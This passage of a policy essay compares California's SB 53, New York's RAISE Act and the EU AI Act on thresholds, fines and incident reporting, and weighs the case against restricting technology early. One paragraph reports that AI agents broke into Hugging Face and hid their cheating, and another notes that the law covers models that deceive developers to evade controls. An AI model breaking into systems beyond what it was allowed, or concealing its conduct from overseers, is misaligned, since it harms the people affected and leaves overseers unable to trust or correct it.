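| Computing power used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Over 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
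| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025 |

The EU's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk uses were due to follow in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

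The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but no federal statute overrides them yet (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). As first written, the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress, would have barred new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it so that it would replace only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

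### Harms that fall between the categories

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) notes that SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk rather than bias, misinformation or privacy. California covers some of these harms in other laws, such as those on deepfakes. The more serious gap is harm that is large only when many small cases are added up.

The words "single incident" cause much of this gap. If an AI agent stole $100,000 from each of 20,000 people over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but neither state law would count it as catastrophic unless a court treated the thefts as one incident. A slow decline in trust or in people's judgement, the kind of accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes, would not qualify. A market crash would not qualify either, because both laws exclude losses in share value.

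Reporting rules may also fail to cover near-misses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died and no billion-dollar loss came to light. SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did hide their cheating, but lawyers could argue about both conditions. The original New York law would have covered the break-in more clearly, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this was evidence of increased risk.

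The EU's definition of systemic risk is not limited to single incidents, so it could include harm that accumulates. The EU's voluntary code to help developers comply concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to Li and colleagues' concern about chatbots that gradually influence their users. But a developer that checks a model before release will still find it hard to detect harm that appears only after years of conversations.

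A threshold suits harm that arrives all at once. When harm accumulates, somebody has to measure the total over time, as scientists measured ozone, and have the authority to act on it. Phillips-Robins proposed in 2022 that every relevant American agency should report annually on the catastrophic risks in its field. Such reports could also cover slow harms if agencies looked for more than sudden disasters.

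### The case against restricting technology early

A restriction has drawbacks even when the danger turns out to be small. Until the late 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, so software companies made weaker versions for foreign customers. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption, which let attackers read users' private traffic.

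Industry groups estimate much higher costs for AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), 561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. It is therefore weak evidence of what the existing laws cost.

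Rules can also protect established companies. If compliance costs 5 million dollars a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a firm with sales of 500 million, but 0.01 per cent for one with sales of 50 billion. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses. This is a poor argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to developers with revenue above 500 million dollars, but a better one against a licensing system, in which a government could decide who may build advanced AI and existing companies could influence the conditions.

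In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma with any new technology. Early on, a government can easily change the technology's course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Legislators writing AI laws have faced the first half of this dilemma. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on it. The computing thresholds may also soon be outdated if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. SB 53 requires officials to review its definitions every year.

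One response is mandatory transparency, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency also addresses the first of Shavell's factors by giving regulators some of what the companies know. But it does not stop a company from honestly reporting a serious risk and releasing the model anyway.

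Collingridge's dilemma assumes that late correction is difficult but possible. Problems with phones can be corrected late, but human extinction can't be, and the release of an open model may not be either, since nobody can recall the copies. If clear evidence of a catastrophe would arrive only with the catastrophe itself, a government can prevent it only by acting on weaker evidence.

A mistaken restriction can do permanent harm, though people who favour restraint sometimes treat it as harmless because a government can lift it later. Patients can die while a useful medicine is delayed, and the restriction can be hard to lift because it creates officials and companies with an interest in keeping it. The case for restricting a technology early is therefore good only when the possible loss is permanent and much larger than the benefits of going ahead. The case is stronger if the restriction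 can be narrow, such as a safety test before release for a handful of models.

Governments can also begin with modest limits and tighten them as they learn more, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. That worked because the ozone layer thinned over decades. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, so the rules for laboratories that handle such viruses have to be adequate before the first one escapes.
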